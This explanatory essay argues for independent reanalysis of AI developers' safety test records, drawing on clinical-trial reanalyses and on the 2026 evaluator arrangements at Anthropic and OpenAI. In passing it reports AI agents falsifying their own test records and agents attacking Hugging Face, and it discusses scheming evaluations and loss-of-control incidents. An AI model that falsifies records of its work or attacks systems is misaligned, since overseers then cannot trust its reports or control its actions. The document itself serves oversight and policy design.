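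Each entry should say how many runs the developer plans, how it will count them and what result would worry it. Many published tests lack this kind of planning. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute criticised tests for "scheming", in which researchers look for signs that a model is secretly working against its instructions. It found that many had no hypothesis and no control condition to compare the results with, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*

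Developers run too many tests during training to register each one by hand. They could register only the tests whose results they publish or use to decide whether a model is safe to release. But then a developer could try a test informally first and register it after learning the likely result. To prevent this, the harness could automatically log every run of a registered set of tasks, including runs from before the set was registered.

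### Records, models and somewhere to read them

The rosiglitazone team couldn't recheck its count of deaths because it had lost access to GSK's files. A developer should have to keep the test records, the harness, the scoring code and the exact model for a fixed period. The team proposed five years after publication for trial data, which seems reasonable for AI tests too.

Storing a copy of a model is fairly easy. A model's parameters are the numbers it learns during training. A trillion of them, at two bytes each, take up about two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. It costs more to guard the copy against theft and to keep software and chips that can still run it.

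Test records also need protection from the models they describe, since OpenAI's agents had falsified some of theirs. A system that the model can't reach could write the log and compute a *hash*, a short code that changes if even one character of the file is altered. The developer would send the hash to the register on the day of the test, and an analyst who received the file a year later could use it to check that the file hadn't changed. A matching hash wouldn't prove that the log was accurate when it was written.

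Analysts also need a workspace suited to the records. With GSK's one-page viewer, the Study 329 team could read only a third of the case report forms. A single AI test record can be much longer than one of those forms, so analysts must be able to search all the records at once and run their own programs on them. They will probably need an AI model to do much of the reading. It should come from a different company, because Wijk and colleagues had to rely on a model that was involved in the incident they were investigating. Analysts also need enough computing power to repeat a test, and access that continues after they leave the building.

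Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has accepted part of this requirement. In October 2026 it gave six METR employees company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

### Choosing and paying the analysts

On Vivli, companies refused several projects that would have checked their trials, while at YODA, Yale decided whether to approve such projects. AI developers currently have even more control than the companies on Vivli, because they choose the evaluators as well as the questions. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, says in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Wijk and colleagues admitted something similar, that fear of putting developers off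 had affected their report.

The gatekeeper should therefore be a university or public agency that picks both the tests and the people who check them. It should choose some tests at random, so that being checked doesn't imply an accusation, and accept requests to check others. A levy on all large developers could pay for it, since voluntary funding like YODA's can stop at any time. All of this is inference, although the experts quoted by The Indian Express also worry about companies choosing their own reviewers.

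The analysts need to be paid, because YODA found that researchers who reanalyse trials as a sideline often don't finish. Anthropic says its evaluators must have no stake in the company and must not depend on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. A levy would meet that condition better than fees from the company being tested.

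Two teams should check the most important tests, as they did for the Infuse trials. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show that AI tests leave at least as much room for judgement as those trials did. Paying for two teams on every test would be wasteful, so the gatekeeper could use a second team only for tests that determine whether a company releases a model.

### Deadlines and replies

No rule required drug companies to respond quickly when Siebert and colleagues asked for trial data. A reanalysis system for AI tests needs one deadline for handing over records and another for publishing the analysis. METR has asked developers to allow timely publication and private interviews with staff, and to be open about redactions and limits on access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

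The developer should also have to answer the findings in public. This is another inference from the trials, since neither GSK nor the journal had to answer the findings of the Study 329 reanalysis. A developer could reply to each finding within two weeks, saying whether it accepts the finding and what it will change.

### One invented test from start to finish

Suppose a developer called Calder wants to know whether its new model could help an untrained person with the laboratory work behind a dangerous virus. It writes 40 tasks in which the model must work out why an experiment failed. On 1 March it registers the test, with five runs of each task, 200 in total. In the entry, Calder names the model version and the harness, and says it will add stronger safeguards before release if the model passes at least 40% of the runs. Like the protocol of the back-pain trial, the entry has a gap, since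 it has no rule for counting runs in which the model refuses to answer.

Calder runs the test on 3 March, and its logging system sends the hashes to the register. On 20 March the company releases the model and reports that it passed 66 of the 200 runs, or 33%.

A university office runs the register and draws this test at random from the tests that supported the month's releases. Calder has three working days to upload the records to the office's secure workspace. When the office compares the files with the automatic log, it finds 260 runs of these tasks. The extra 60 come from an unregistered trial run in February, in which the model passed 27, or 45%. Calder explains that its scoring code had been passing vague answers, so it made the code stricter before the registered test.

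The office pays two teams to work independently. Each registers a plan before reading the records, and the whole process takes five weeks. Both find Calder's explanation partly right. Five of the 27 answers that passed in February were too vague, which leaves 22 passes out of 60, or 37%. But in the registered test, the tightened code rejected eight correct answers, the harness crashed in ten runs, and the model refused to answer in 24. Calder had counted all 42 of these runs as failures.

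| Treatment of the 200 registered runs | Passes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Calder's published count | 66 of 200 | 33.0% |
| Correct the eight scoring errors | 74 of 200 | 37.0% |
| Also leave out the ten crashes | 74 of 190 | 38.9% |
| Also leave out the 24 refusals | 74 of 166 | 44.6% |

One team reports 38.9%. It counts refusals as failures because a model that refuses hasn't helped anyone. The other team reports 44.6%. It doesn't count them as failures, because people often find ways around refusals and the test was meant to measure what the model can do. Calder's threshold of 40% falls between the two results.

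Since Calder kept the model, the teams can ask for a retest on a version that the company trained not to refuse. That version passes 88 of 200 runs, or 44%, compared with Calder's 33%, which had looked comfortably below the threshold. If all the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be 37% to 51%. But a model that solves a task once will probably solve it again, so the five runs of each task aren't independent. If the five runs always agreed, the test would have only 40 independent results, and the interval would be 29% to 59%. The true interval lies somewhere between these two, so 40 tasks are too few to tell which side of the threshold the model is on.

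The teams send their drafts to Calder at the end of April. Calder has a week to point out mistakes and ask the office to remove hazardous details, but the office decides which requests to grant. Both reports appear on 8 May, seven weeks after the model's release. They give the number of runs in each category and explain how the teams classified them, without printing the tasks or the answers. Calder must reply by 22 May. It accepts the scoring errors, disputes the treatment of refusals and agrees to write 100 more tasks before testing its next model. A regulator would have to decide whether Calder should also add the safeguards now, because the reanalysis has only shown that the test can't rule out the need for them.

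### Dangerous answers and private conversations

Calder's records might contain useful advice on handling a virus, so they shouldn't be posted on a public website. Anthropic says it keeps some safety information private partly because malicious people could use it. That risk justifies vetting analysts and keeping the data in a secure workspace, but not withholding it from every outsider.

It also doesn't justify letting the developer approve the report. Anthropic has asked SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, to review the chemical and biological weapons chapter of its August 2026 risk report. NDTV reports that SecureBio is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, where evaluators need the company's approval to publish. Someone should check such a review for dangerous details, but that could be a government biosecurity office with no stake in whether the review makes Anthropic look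 good.

Privacy should be a smaller problem than in medicine, because most test records contain only invented people and a model's answers. The problem grows when a developer builds tests from real conversations or looks for misbehaviour in everyday use. Anthropic withholds customer data even from METR. A developer could replace names and other details before sharing such records, but GSK's deletion of the original wording of adverse events shows that such edits can remove the evidence an analyst needs.

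### Trade secrets

Developers object most strongly to the risk of leaks to their rivals. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic and OpenAI worried that evaluators might take confidential information to a competitor. The proposals under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at the same time.

These fears are reasonable for companies that spend billions on research, but both remedies have drawbacks. Employees will be less frank in front of a colleague who is there to watch. An exclusivity rule would shrink a small pool of experts, and an evaluator with only one client would find it harder to criticise that client. Anthropic has found a better compromise with METR. Clubic reports that binding agreements cover the embedded team, and that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the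 team's work.

Disputes are harder when the information is both secret and relevant to safety. Anthropic generally withholds details of its models' architecture, but says it will try to share them when there is a strong enough reason. A reanalyst checking a test score usually doesn't need them. The raw chain of thought is more important, because METR and Redwood used it to work out why the agents had attacked Hugging Face. Developers presumably guard it partly because rivals could use it to train their own models. A secure workspace would protect the chain of thought at least as well as it protects patients' records.

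The remaining question is who makes the final decision about what to publish. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed that they should have "editorial independence". But as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, people familiar with the talks told Reuters, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. Reuters saw one existing contract that bars evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If the company decides what counts as confidential, it could use such a clause to suppress almost anything, so a gatekeeper should settle disputes over redactions.

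### Leaked questions and withdrawn models

Unlike a patient in a drug trial, a model can learn the answers to its test. If outsiders copy the tasks and post them online, developers may accidentally train the next model on them. Suppose ten of Calder's 40 tasks leak and a later model memorises the answers. If it would otherwise have passed 33% of the runs, it will now pass about 50%. That would be a false alarm, and the developer could also blame the leak the next time a model scores 50% through real ability.

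Keeping the tasks in the secure workspace reduces this risk. The gatekeeper could also withhold some tasks from everyone, including the developer's training staff, and compare scores on those tasks with scores on the rest. Once a test is too easy to be useful, the developer could publish all the tasks that aren't hazardous, and anyone could then check the old scores.

Withdrawn models, such as the one OpenAI encrypted after the Hugging Face attack, are harder to retest. Encryption doesn't destroy a model, so the developer could keep the encrypted copy and give the gatekeeper one of the two keys needed to open it. Neither could then run the model alone. Retests would run on computers with no internet connection. If even that seemed too dangerous, analysts would have to rely on the old records.

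### Months in medicine, weeks in AI

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that the leading model stays ahead for a median of about seven weeks. The table compares several checks with that period. The last column is only a rough guide, since some models lead for much longer than others.

| Check | Time | Seven-week periods |
|---|---|---|
| Infuse: teams receive data to publication | 18 months | about 11 |
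| SMART-AF heart catheter: proposal to final analysis | 11 months | about 7 |
| European drug approvals: median wait for data alone | 253 days | about 5 |
| Apollo Research's work at OpenAI (planned) | 4 months | about 2.5 |
| Transluce's first assessment at OpenAI (planned) | 6 weeks | just under 1 |
| Hugging Face: last day investigated to outside report | 44 days | just under 1 |

A reanalysis as slow as the Infuse reviews would take about ten times as long as a leading AI model keeps its lead. But trial reanalyses are slow mostly for reasons that need not apply to AI. Lawyers negotiate each contract separately, companies have to remove patients' details from old files, and the analysts often work unpaid in their spare time. METR and Redwood took about six weeks, and might have been quicker if OpenAI had supplied the larger set of records before their last visit.

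A model also still matters after it loses the lead. Millions of people may go on using it, and its developer will probably test the next model with much of the same scoring code. If Calder's code rejects correct answers, even a late report can stop the company from repeating the mistake.

But a late report can't prevent a dangerous release. For the few tests used to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, one team could do a quick check beforehand of only the scoring code, the number of runs and a random sample of failures. In Calder's case, that might have taken a week and found most of the problems. Developers in close competition would resent even a week's delay, and their objection would be fair if their competitors didn't have to wait too.

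### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's argument that such people can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same.

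A month later, Anthropic gave METR's team access. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or practices, though it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly that it thinks a redaction was unjustified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. These terms are much better than those METR had when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI.

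Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The company concedes that the comparison isn't perfect. An important difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

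ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors can get source code and training and evaluation data, and can talk to staff, depending on what each evaluation needs. METR's access includes saved copies of the model from different stages of training and records of its training and test runs. These are the AI equivalent of participant data, but METR gets them for only one training run. OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey.

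The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and none of the four is checking whether the company follows its own safety rules. This criticism seems fair, because employees don't normally need a separate agreement for each question they investigate. OpenAI does describe the agreements as a first phase and plans a longer assessment by Transluce, with broader access, in early 2027.

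OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from what it publishes, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can say so. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was one of these.

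thezvi also reports criticism from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. All three had worked closely on the METR report about Hugging Face, and they say the new structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants to hide. They may have a grievance, but they also know better than most outsiders what evaluators would need to ask for.

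### The White House accord and the law

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, and work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to the text quoted in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026). An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

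Under the accord, the auditor checks whether a company's controls work as intended, not whether its published test scores are right. The accord doesn't name a common auditor or a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. A company could probably comply by hiring a friendly consultancy and showing the report only to its board.

| Arrangement | Who picks the evaluator | What the evaluator can see | Who gets the findings |
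|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Anthropic | Most internal information, but not customer data, legal advice or (usually) model architecture | The public, with redactions that METR can dispute |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | Anthropic | Material for a narrow review | The public, if Anthropic approves |
| OpenAI and METR | OpenAI | Test and training records from one training run | OpenAI has promised public reporting |
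| OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI | Selected models, training data and test results | The public, with redactions that Apollo can explain |
| White House accord | Each company | Left open | A committee of the company's board |

Anthropic and OpenAI therefore let a few chosen evaluators see test records, while everyone else gets the evaluators' opinions and the evidence left after redaction. The accord promises only an opinion, and not to the public. If METR misread records at Anthropic, another team couldn't find the mistake by rereading them. A critic of the rosiglitazone paper could, at least in principle, have applied for GSK's data and checked the paper against it.

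Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and to request access to a model, including its source code. The Act's code of practice, published in July 2025, asks signatories to use independent outside evaluators for their riskiest models, with some exceptions. It also asks them to give the EU's AI Office a small random sample of inputs and outputs from the relevant tests. These are real test records, but they go to the regulator. The European Medicines Agency is in a similar position, since it can ask companies for patient-level data but has seldom had the staff to make much use of it.

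In the United States, Anthropic backed transparency bills in California, New York and Illinois (SB 315). By June 2026, Amodei thought such laws were no longer enough, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. He called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and for a government agency that could block dangerous models. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included auditing and embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. A law of this kind could remove the company's power to dismiss the evaluator. It would allow reanalysis only if the evaluator, or someone else, could also obtain the records of the company's own tests.

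Evaluators have published their own minimum conditions in a letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They ask for independent control of their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. These conditions would make individual investigations more trustworthy. But Calder's unregistered February runs could still go unnoticed unless someone also kept a register.

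Lawsuits may make some records public in the meantime, as New York's lawsuit against GSK did for Study 329. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro.
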